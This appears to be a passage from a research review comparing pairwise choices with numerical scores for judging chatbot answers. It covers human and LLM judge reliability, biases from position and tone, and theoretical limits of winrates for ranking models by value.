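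Many disagreements between raters are about whether a pair is tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement was .47 (alpha). In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another chose a winner. When both chose a winner, their average agreement was .68 (kappa).

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Another person probably wouldn't predict these users' choices much better than the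 users themselves did.

Agreement falls when two answers are close in quality because small influences then decide the choice. If each person independently picks the better answer with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% if p is 90%, 58% if p is 70% and 50% if p is 50%. An agreement rate therefore depends on which answers people compare and how carefully they compare them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research reports written by AI, found much higher agreement on three systems of clearly different quality than on six that included several similar ones.

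Ties follow the same pattern when enough votes are available. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each and found that pairs with a larger winning margin tended to have a smaller share of ties (correlation −0.575). Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between ties and the gap in strength between two models. The results may differ because averaging hundreds of votes per pair can reveal a tendency too weak to see in single votes.

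Averaging can also turn noisy votes into a stable result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, randomly split its votes into two halves and estimated preferences separately in each. The estimates had a reliability of about .97. The same data can produce both 66% agreement between voters and a highly repeatable winrate.

### Language models as judges

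Developers often replace human raters with LLM judges, which are cheap enough to repeat a judgment many times. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used about 350,000 such judgments to work out how reliably a test can rank chat systems. If one judge scores the answers, then even with unlimited questions the reliability can't exceed

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj),

where σ²_s is the variance in quality between systems and σ²_sj is the variance that arises because different judges favour different systems. More questions don't reduce σ²_sj, because a judge with a soft spot for one system has it on every question.

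| Format | Judges | Ceiling with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 5, four sets of questions | Drawn from nine, some old or weak | .600 to .792 |
| Scores from 0 to 5, same questions | Drawn from six current models | .798 to .929 |
| Choice against a fixed opponent | Drawn from four | .986 |

Choices are much more reliable than the scores in the first row, but their advantage over the scores in the second is uncertain. The comparison test covered only 11 systems and about 20 questions, and the systems ranged from a 2023 model to a 2026 one, which makes them easier to tell apart. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling for choices was .954 to .974, with a margin of error that reaches down to .824. Three of the four score ceilings for current judges are above .824. Better scoring instructions also helped on MT-Bench questions, where Anand raised the ceiling for scores from .623 to .798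 by using the test's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and some reference answers.

Choices look much less reliable in Yagubyan's results. He had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge two good answers to each of 29 questions. Each model compared every pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's most common verdict, and on one question the figure was 56%. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences in quality.

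Both results can be true because Anand measured how reliable a ranking is over many questions, while Yagubyan measured how reliable single verdicts are. Suppose a judge picks model A's answer 60% of the time on every question. Any one verdict has a 40% chance of going to B, but over 1,000 questions A's winrate will almost always fall between 57% and 63%. Anand's systems also won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, whereas Yagubyan selected answers of similar quality. Even then, the instability was concentrated in about half of the 29 questions. On the other 14, only 2.9% of choices went against the majority.

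Scores were no more stable than pairwise choices in Yagubyan's experiment. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85. Ignoring rounding, a true gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points would be reversed in roughly 34–41% of cases. The average scores looked steady because each combined 50 judgments.

Nearly equal scores don't prove that two answers are equally good, either. Yagubyan's answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to show a difference. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers by scoring them and by comparing them directly, then checked the results against reference scores supplied with the data. Although GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same score in 59.8%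 of pairs. It declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. Among the 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different reference scores, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time, so most of those choices reflected real differences that its scores didn't show. Its choices were right for 66.3% of pairs with a small difference and 94.1% of those with a large one.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in pairs where one answer contained a planted error. LLM judges scored the correct answer higher in 63.0% of pairs, gave equal scores in 35.9%, and scored the flawed answer higher in about 1%. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time. If ties count as half right, scoring was right 81% of the time, 8 points less than direct comparison. Nearly all of that difference came from breaking ties, though direct comparison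 also favored the flawed answer more often than scoring did.

Comparisons also add an error that separate scores avoid, because the order of the answers can sway the judge. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the typical winrate improvement he found in published papers (7.0 points). Repeating a judgment in the same order doesn't reveal this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested LLM judges and found two that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position. Showing each pair in both orders removes the average effect but doubles the number of judgments.

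### How large the advantage is

We can compare the human studies on a common scale by using the formula for averaging ratings to calculate how many scores we would need to average to match the reliability of one person's choices.

| Items | Reliability of choices | Reliability of scores | Scores needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (agreement between experts) | .74 | .62 | 1.7 |
| Faces, distinctiveness (agreement with oneself) | .66 | .53 | 1.7 |
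| Faces, trustworthiness (agreement with oneself) | .76 | .63 | 1.9 |
| Chat answers (agreement between students) | .40 | .38 | 1.1 |

These figures suggest that one choice is worth 1.1 to 1.9 scores when the same person judges all the items. They are rough, and they don't account for the extra comparisons behind the choices in the first three rows. The lowest figure is the only one for chat answers. The advantage of choices is larger if different people score different models, because differences in leniency no longer cancel out.

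The advantage of pairwise choices also grows when scores cluster, as they did for GPT-5. But if the answers are actually close in value, a single choice is unreliable too, and more judgments are needed to tell which model is ahead.

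## When a score and a choice disagree, which one is right?

A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge who always picks the longer of two answers is consistent, even when the shorter one is better. Choices are modestly more reliable than scores, but that doesn't settle which better reflects an answer's value to the user. The question matters because the answer with the higher score may lose when people see both answers together.

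### Scores and choices for the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first study to directly compare the two formats on answers from language models. It used 500 pairs of answers, each pair written by a small model, Alpaca-7B, in response to the same request. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored single answers from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose one or called a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and treated the answer with the higher score as the winner. The choices gave the same verdict as the scores in only 40.6% of pairs. The researchers also ran the comparison on about 42,000 pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge in both formats.

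| Result of scores and choices | People | People, if unrelated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 33% | 42.0% | 38% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 46% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20% | 8.9% | 11% |

The "if unrelated" columns show the results we would expect if the two formats were unrelated but each kept its overall shares of ties and wins.

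Most of the mismatches are pairs where one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two formats had opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. That is about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner, compared with the half expected by chance. Ties in one format barely predicted ties in the other. Choosers called a tie in 33% of the pairs with equal scores and in 31% of all pairs.

Different people gave the scores and the choices, 13 workers for each, so the human figures mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth chooser matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the scores matched the choices about 63% of the time, so they predicted the choices about as well as an extra chooser did. If both formats measure the same thing,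 three people's combined scores should do better than one chooser, because averaging reduces noise. The format therefore probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figure of 60% disagreement suggests.

GPT-3.5 gave both the scores and the choices, and it still picked opposite winners in 38% of the pairs where both formats produced a winner, so differences between people can't be the only cause of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 was a weak judge, though, and GPT-4 contradicted itself somewhat less in a smaller test. Its overall mismatch was 50%, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5.

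Many of the disagreements between scores and choices involve answers of similar quality. The two answers' scores differed by 1.28 points on average when a person's scores and choice favoured different answers, and by 1.58 points when they favoured the same one. A single person's score typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, so noise alone could change which answer scored higher in many of these pairs.

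Some contradictions arise because scorers compare each answer with the request, while choosers compare the answers with each other. One request asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, of 15 to 30 words, that used each name only once. The first answer was short but had no blank. The second was a long story about peeling an orange that broke nearly every rule. Scorers gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, and listed the broken rules in their comments. Two of three choosers preferred the second answer, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Another pair might show the opposite, as the paper's abstract describes a case where scorers rewarded a dense answer and choosers preferred accuracy.

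Bansal and colleagues also had annotators score two answers while looking at both. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores put the answers in a different order than the scores given to each answer alone. The annotators used numbers both times, which suggests that seeing the other answer matters at least as much as whether they give a number or a vote. Noise probably also accounts for part of the mismatch.

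### Each format favours its own kind of training

Developers also use scores and choices to improve models, and the format they pick can affect which model later looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, one on GPT-3.5's scores and the other on its choices. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. People judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

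When people chose between answers, a random Alpaca answer had a winrate of 33.9%. Selecting answers with the score-trained reward model raised it to 39.2%, and selecting them with the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people scored the answers and the researchers counted the higher score as a win, the score-trained model raised the winrate by 5.0 points and the choice-trained one by 4.3. Training on choices therefore looked about twice as useful as training on scores when people chose between answers, but no better when they scored them. The 0.7-point difference between the gains in the scored evaluation is well within the noise for 553 requests.

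A repeat with a different type of reward model, and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, gave a clearer reversal.

| Feedback used to select answers | Winrate from choices | Winrate from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Choices | 47.3% | 42.0% |

Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers. Each version again did better in its own format, but only by 1.0 to 1.3 points, which is too little to count as separate evidence.

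Random error can't easily explain the reversal in the table. If scores and choices were two noisy measures of the same value, neither evaluation would systematically favour the reward model trained on its own format. At least one format must reflect something besides value. Some of the effect may be specific to GPT-3.5, which supplied both the training feedback and the evaluation in that test, but the human choices also favoured the choice-trained reward model. When a model is trained on pairwise choices, a higher winrate may therefore partly reflect how well it has adapted to that format.

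### Judging side by side and judging alone

Psychologists had found similar reversals long before chatbots. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies of them and distinguished joint evaluation, where people see the options together, from separate evaluation, where they see one at a time. In a well-known example, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries.

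| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
| Price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who saw only one dictionary therefore relied on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries and gave that more weight. Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals with the evaluability hypothesis, under which a feature that is hard to assess without a comparison has little influence on separate judgments, even when it is important.

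In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets judged the larger one more favourably. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this and two related experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. According to *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, the preference for the smaller option appeared in all three experiments among 403 people. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

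People who judge something alone still compare it with other things of its kind. Most would say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, although the cabin is much bigger. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues showed that this habit affects numbers as well as words. They gave 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Texas first a case of physical injury or financial harm, then a case of the other kind. In one pair, a child needed hospital care after a childproof cap failed, and a company sold repainted cars as new. Some people rated from 0 to 8 how much punishment each company deserved, and others set an award in dollars.

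The median award for the injury cases was $1 million when people judged them alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with a financial case. Awards for the financial cases didn't change significantly. People who judged an injury case alone compared it with other injuries, so they gave little weight to the fact that injuries are generally worse than financial losses. The ratings from 0 to 8 shifted in the same way, so a bounded scale doesn't prevent the problem.

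Ratings of chat answers may have this weakness too. A user could give a 5 to both a limerick and an explanation of a drug interaction because each is excellent for its kind, even though the explanation is worth far more to her. An average rating would then miss much of the difference in value between requests.

This habit doesn't explain reversals between two answers to the same request, because both belong to the same category, and Sunstein and colleagues expect rankings within a category to stay the same. Evaluability explains these reversals better, since one answer may contain a detail whose presence or absence is hard to judge when each answer is seen alone.

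### Which situation resembles ordinary use?

A chatbot user normally gets one answer, so a rating of that answer is closer to her experience than a vote between two. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will affect them when they later experience only one. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. In the first, people who considered several sales figures for a book together, such as 80 and 160 copies, again overestimated how much the difference would affect their happiness. The replication database FORRT lists the overall result as mixed.

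But a judgment made under conditions like ordinary use can still be wrong about an answer's value. If the tenant who wants to leave her lease early saw only the friendly answer, she might give it a 5 because she wouldn't know that it omits the notice period. If she also saw the answer that states the period, she would easily notice the omission, which could cost her a month's rent. Her choice would then reflect the answers' value better than her score.

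Suppose a user asks about a notice period and both answers state it, but one also has a neatly formatted summary. When she sees them side by side, she may vote for the one with the summary, even though she wouldn't have missed it if she had seen only the other answer. Equal scores would be more accurate here. A choice deserves more trust when the comparison exposes a difference that affects the user than when it draws her attention to one that doesn't. If both answers contain a mistake she can't recognise, neither her scores nor her choice will reveal it.

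### Confident wording and other distractions

A difference in tone is easy to see and may have nothing to do with quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily tone sways LLM judges. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families first judged pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. The researchers then told an OpenAI model to rewrite the losing answer in a different tone but keep all its facts and mistakes, and checked whether the verdict flipped.

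| Change to the losing answer | Flips with choices | Flips with scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Some of these flips may be reasonable, because MT-Bench includes open-ended questions, and a user might find a clearer or more confident version of the same answer more useful. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 400 requests that had strict formatting rules, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in tone, the judges correctly gave a tie in 85–93% of pairs when scoring the answers, and in 2–7% when choosing between them.

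Resisting distraction is useful only if the scores also separate better answers from worse ones, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would resist distraction too. In this test, when one answer broke a rule, the two larger judges usually scored it lower, and they continued to do so after the researchers made it sound more assertive. The judges' choices became much less accurate after the same change, especially when the answer broke only one or two of its three rules.

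*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why other studies found choices more accurate. The researchers tested the same LLM judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer reads well but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Ordinary, scores | Ordinary, choices | Adversarial, scores | Adversarial, choices |
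|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Four of the judges did better with choices on ordinary answers but with scores on adversarial ones. The fifth, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did better with scores on both. Tied scores may have lowered the results for scoring on ordinary answers, but choices also did better in a test of 358 ordinary pairs that used fractional scores and had no ties in the human verdicts. GPT-4o's gap on the adversarial pairs was only 1.9 points, which could be chance. All these judges are old by late-2026 standards, and current models may be less affected by distracting features in an answer.

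Jeong and colleagues also found evidence that seeing both answers causes the errors. When GPT-3.5 assessed each adversarial answer on its own, then chose between the two with its assessments in view, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%. When it wrote separate assessments while it could see both answers, accuracy reached only 37.6%. The researchers also checked 100 wrong verdicts by hand and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the answers' weaknesses but still picked the wrong one.

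These experiments tested language models, and people may react differently. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the answers people chose and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. This is some evidence that people don't simply prefer longer text, though all the answers were short.

### Why rankings can be right when many votes are not

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, checked how well winrates rank models when style decides so many comparisons. They used five tests with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and collected written answers from 10 to 27 models per test. The judge, a small OpenAI model (gpt-oss-20b), compared two answers without seeing the solution and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. They then fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to these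 choices.

On four of the five tests, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, of which the judge itself could answer only 4.9%. On that test, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order when the judge compared answers, and 38.2% were when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Averaged over all five tests, the two methods worked about equally well, and marking did slightly better with the stronger judge, o3.

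Corrections for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own company barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the vote. "Echo", where a model repeats itself after giving its final answer, did affect those votes. Adding echo to the first answer in such pairs reduced its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, echo had no clear effect. Models that echoed also tended to be less accurate, so this superficial cue helped the judge rank them.

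A small calculation shows when style can change a ranking. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, independently of each other. A alone is right on 28% of questions, B alone on 18%, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 54%. Assume the judge always recognises a lone correct answer and otherwise decides by style. If A wins a share q of those style votes, then

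A's winrate = 0.28 + 0.54q.

If the two models split the style votes evenly (q = 1/2), A's winrate is 55% and the ranking is correct, even though style decided more than half of the votes. The ranking reverses if B wins more than about 59% of the style votes. If A were right on 80% of questions and B on 50%, B would have to win more than 80% of the style votes to reverse the ranking. Style is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when it consistently favours one model and the models are close in quality.

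Tripathi and colleagues created such a consistent advantage by rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six models to sound more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on choices, while a ranking based on scores changed less. In Remeli and Hardt's tests, nobody had adapted the models' style to the judge, and the models differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point.

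Their result also covers a narrower question than most chatbot votes, because the judge had to say which answer was correct. Users can vote for whichever answer they like, often on requests with no single correct answer. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons. Such training could teach a model to sound right even when it is wrong, which would weaken or remove the link between style and accuracy that helped their judge.

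## What does a winrate miss when some requests matter more than others?

A winrate counts every request equally, although a wrong answer about medicine can harm a user far more than a clumsy sentence in an email. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three requests. Model B makes a dangerous medical error that model A avoids, but B has the higher winrate because it does slightly better on the other two.

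| Request | Value of A's answer minus value of B's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | +100 | A |
| Second request | −0.2 | B |
| Third request | −0.2 | B |
| Average | +33.2 | |

B has a winrate of 67%, but A's answers are worth 33.2 more on average. A would still be ahead on average even if its medical answer were worth only 0.5 more than B's. If the medical answer is worth 100 more, B could win 499 out of 500 requests by 0.2 each, for a winrate of 99.8%, and still be the less valuable model.

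Differences in importance don't always make a winrate misleading. If A wins a share W of the requests and there are no ties, A is worth more on average when

W × (average size of A's wins) > (1 − W) × (average size of B's wins).

If two models' wins are equally large on average, the model with more wins is worth more, however much the requests vary in importance. The model with fewer wins is worth more only if it wins by enough on the requests that matter more. A model with a 33% winrate is worth more than its opponent if its wins are over twice as large as its losses. At a 45% winrate, wins that are 23% larger are enough, so the winrate is most likely to favor the wrong model when the contest is close.

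### Why more votes don't help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can solve this problem with comparisons alone. Write π ≿ π′ if a person likes model π at least as much as model π′. Her preferences between models determine which answer to each request she prefers. Let D be a dataset of N such comparisons, and let F be the set of models the developer can choose from. The theorem says that there is no rule f for which

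f(D, F) ≿ π for every model π in F

holds for every possible preference ≿ and every set F. In other words, any rule that uses only comparisons between answers to the same request will sometimes pick the wrong model. This is true even if the comparisons contain no mistakes and N is as large as the developer likes.

Suppose two models, A and B, behave identically except that A gives a better answer about the dose of a drug and B writes a better cover letter. A patient would follow B's advice about the dose, but a pharmacist would immediately spot the error.

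| Person | Value of A's advantage on the dose | Value of B's advantage on the letter | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Pharmacist | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

Both people vote for A on the dose and for B on the letter. A rule based only on their votes has to choose the same model for both, so it chooses wrongly for one of them. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the two people vote the same way on every other comparison. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because any random rule picks the wrong model for one of them at least half the time.

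Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference in the theorem as the developer's own, so the theorem is not about disagreement between users. The patient and the pharmacist stand for two preferences that the developer might have, and the votes don't show which one the developer has.

Another of their results shows what information is missing. Under their assumptions, a person compares models by adding up a value r(x, y) for each answer y to each request x. A second set of values r′ represents the same preference between models only if

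r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number that is the same for all requests and b(x) can differ between requests. The votes, however, stay the same even if each request has its own positive multiplier a(x). These multipliers act as importance weights, and error-free votes contain no information about them. The freedom to choose b(x) also means that a developer doesn't need to know how good each answer is, only how much better one is than another.

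### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Whitfill and Slocum assume that a user can rank any two models, that her rankings are consistent and don't jump suddenly, and that mixing each of two models with the same third model doesn't change which one she prefers. These assumptions imply that she adds up value over requests. Someone who judges a model only by its worst answer doesn't do this. But allowing for such people wouldn't fix the winrate, because it already fails for some preferences that satisfy the assumptions.

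The restriction to comparing answers to the same request matters more. A developer could instead ask the patient whether she would rather have the correct dose or the better letter. Her answer would distinguish her preferences from the pharmacist's without numerical ratings, though most voting sites don't ask this kind of question.

The noise in real votes might also help measure how much better one answer is than another. If people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, a 90% majority suggests a larger difference than a 60% majority. The Bradley–Terry model uses this assumption to convert majorities into differences in strength. Whitfill and Slocum object that a majority can show how obvious a difference is without showing how much it matters. Removing a glaring spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every vote, so the model would treat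 them as equally large improvements. Most datasets also contain only one vote on each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a majority.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a stronger result about training. They describe a model as a set of strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use for which request. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best possible model can be many times as valuable as the one training produces. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. They also show that this limit remains when votes are noisy and follow one version of the Bradley–Terry model.

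In their simplest example, training has to pick one strategy for all three requests. The values below fit the example's conditions.

| Request | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Comparisons won | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

C never gives the best answer, but it never fails completely, and its total value is the highest. A wins more comparisons because it is slightly better than C on the first two requests, and the comparisons don't measure how much worse it is on the third. A winrate can therefore undervalue a dependable model even when no single request is exceptionally important.

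These theorems show that a method based on comparisons can fail, not that it usually does. When Whitfill and Slocum tested models that differed on only three requests, a method trained on choices alone picked the person's preferred model 83% of the time. However, trade-offs between requests are common. In one of their ordinary training runs, the model's fit to people's choices improved overall but got worse on 27 of 100 tracked examples.

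The model with the higher winrate is certain to be more valuable if it is at least as good on every request and better on some, because it then comes out ahead however the requests are weighted by importance. The conclusion is still fairly safe if the model wins on nearly every request. A model with a 90% winrate is less valuable than its opponent only if its average loss is more than nine times as large as its average win.

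Importance weights can also come from outside the votes. *Joules-to-GDP*, for example, gives each professional task a dollar value. A developer could count a win on a $500 task ten times as much as a win on a $50 task. But a task can be worth far more than the difference between two answers to it. If both models solve the $500 task and one wins for neater formatting, counting that win at $500 greatly overstates its value.

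### Sorting requests into categories

Many leaderboards report separate winrates for categories such as coding, writing and medicine, so a hospital can ignore the coding results and a developer can give medicine more weight than writing. This helps when importance differs mainly between categories, but importance also varies within them. A medical category might include both a question about mixing two drugs and a request for the Latin name of a bone.

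Suppose a test has ten medical requests and ten writing requests. A wins three of the medical requests by 50 each, because B overlooks dangerous drug interactions, and B wins the other seven by 1 each. In writing, A wins six requests and B wins four, all by 1. A's overall winrate is 45%, although its answers are worth far more in total. If the developer now counts medicine five times as much as writing, A's weighted average falls to

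(5 × 30% + 1 × 60%) / 6 = 35%.

The developer was right that medicine matters more, but the correction made the result worse because B wins most of the unimportant medical requests.

Smaller categories reduce this problem but leave fewer votes in each. With 3,000 votes, the margin of error of a winrate near 50% is about 2 percentage points. Dividing those votes equally among 30 categories raises it to about 10 points in each. Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, warns that acting on rankings can leave people worse off when the apparent differences between models are just noise. Someone also has to decide how much each category counts, however small the categories are.

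### What Arena votes show about different kinds of request

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) provides evidence that people want different things in answers to different requests. The study analyzes about 85,000 Chatbot Arena votes, collected in 2024 and 2025, with a method economists use to estimate demand for products. It estimates how the chance of winning a vote depends on features of the answer, such as its length, tone and formatting, and on the model's scores in standard tests. The effect of each feature can vary with the text of the request and from person to person.

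| Feature | Helps with | Helps less or hurts with |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on coding tests | Mathematics and coding | At least half of requests for writing, conversation and information |
| Complex wording | Mathematics and coding | Most requests for practical guidance |
| Tables | Requests for information and practical guidance | Writing |
| High scores on knowledge tests | All requests | None |

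A model can therefore gain or lose wins because the mix of requests changes. The effects also vary within topics, and some change direction, so even a winrate for writing depends on which writing requests people send. Preferences for model capabilities such as coding and knowledge varied more between requests than between users, while preferences for formatting, readability and tone varied more between users.

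In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage records from programs that call language models through two large services, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, and found that no single model dominated across all uses.

This evidence shows that the kind of request affects which answer wins, but it doesn't show how much is at stake in each request. Caoui's method infers the size of a preference from how often people vote for an answer, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling mistakes and dangerous advice applies to it too. Mathematics and coding make up about 21% of English-language votes on Arena but only about 8% of ChatGPT conversations, so Caoui also adjusts the mix of topics to match ordinary ChatGPT use. This adjustment doesn't account for how important each topic is.

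Caoui also couldn't calculate what better models are worth in money from votes alone. Caoui estimates that the benefit to the average user rose by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and converts this into dollars using a separate survey-based estimate that the average American user got $98 a month of value from language models in 2024. The gain comes to about $37–53 a month. If the survey estimate were half as large, the gain in dollars would be too, even with the same votes.

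### How competition for wins can make models alike

If models have different strengths, users can benefit from choosing a different model for each task. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, note that Arena's router, a system that picks a model for each request, scored higher on Arena's leaderboard than any individual model. They argue that winrates can discourage developers from offering models with different strengths.

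In their theory, users choose between models according to the Bradley–Terry model. If A's answer has value v and B's has value u, the chance that the user chooses A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − u)/β)).

Here β stands for the noise in users' choices, not for a model's strength. When β is close to zero, users nearly always choose the better answer, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. The gain in A's winrate from a small improvement in its answer is

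dp/dv = p(1 − p)/β.

A small improvement in an answer raises the winrate most when the model has a 50% chance of winning. If the log-odds of winning equal the difference in quality between the two answers (β = 1), improving an answer's quality by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the winrate in an even contest, 0.9 points if the model already wins 90% of the time, and 0.1 points if it wins 99%. The gains for a model that wins 10% or 1% of the time are the same as for one that wins 90% or 99%, respectively.

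With only two models, one wins with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. Both developers therefore gain the most wins by improving on the same task, the one where p is closest to 1/2.

Users would benefit more if the developers worked on different tasks. If a user chooses A's answer, worth v, with probability p, and otherwise chooses B's answer, worth u, she gets an average value of pv + (1 − p)u. When both models improve by the same small amount on a task, her choice doesn't change and she gains exactly that amount. So if improving A alone gives her 80% of this gain, improving B alone gives her the other 20%. Improving B therefore helps users least on the task where improving A helps them most.

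Improving the weaker model can even harm users. Suppose A's answer is worth 5 and B's improves from 1 to 4, with β = 1. Users choose B 27% of the time instead of 2%, because its answers are easier to confuse with A's. The average value of the answer they choose falls from 4.93 to 4.73.

### Rewarding value as well as wins

Donahue and Raghavan propose replacing the winrate with a weighted winrate:

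weighted winrate = probability that the user chooses the answer × value of the answer.

A model gets more credit for winning with an answer worth 10 than with one worth 2. The measure is somewhat like revenue, which depends on a product's price as well as how many people buy it.

In one of their examples, an existing model has a value of 5 on each of two tasks, and β is 1. A new developer has 12 points of value to divide between the tasks. The table shows the results of their formulas for an even split and for a specialised model.

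| New model's values | Winrate | Average weighted winrate | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A developer who wants the highest winrate builds the first model, which is slightly better than the existing one. Users would get more value from the second, specialised model, since they could use it for the first task and keep using the old model for the other. The weighted winrate gives the developer a reason to build the specialised model.

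Winrates don't always push developers towards similar models. If the new developer had only 8 points, splitting them evenly would give a winrate of 27%, while putting them all on one task would give 48%. In this example, splitting them evenly becomes the better strategy once the new developer has more than 10 points, which is the existing model's total. The argument therefore applies mainly to strong new developers.

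Donahue and Raghavan tested the idea in simulations with scores from MT-Bench-101, which rates models out of 10 on each of 13 kinds of task. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because choosing between models is trivial when one is better at almost everything. They then added a new model, with 120 points to divide among the tasks, to compete with the three weakest models.

| Goal | Best way to divide the 120 points |
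|---|---|
| Winrate | Between 6.1 and 10 points on every task |
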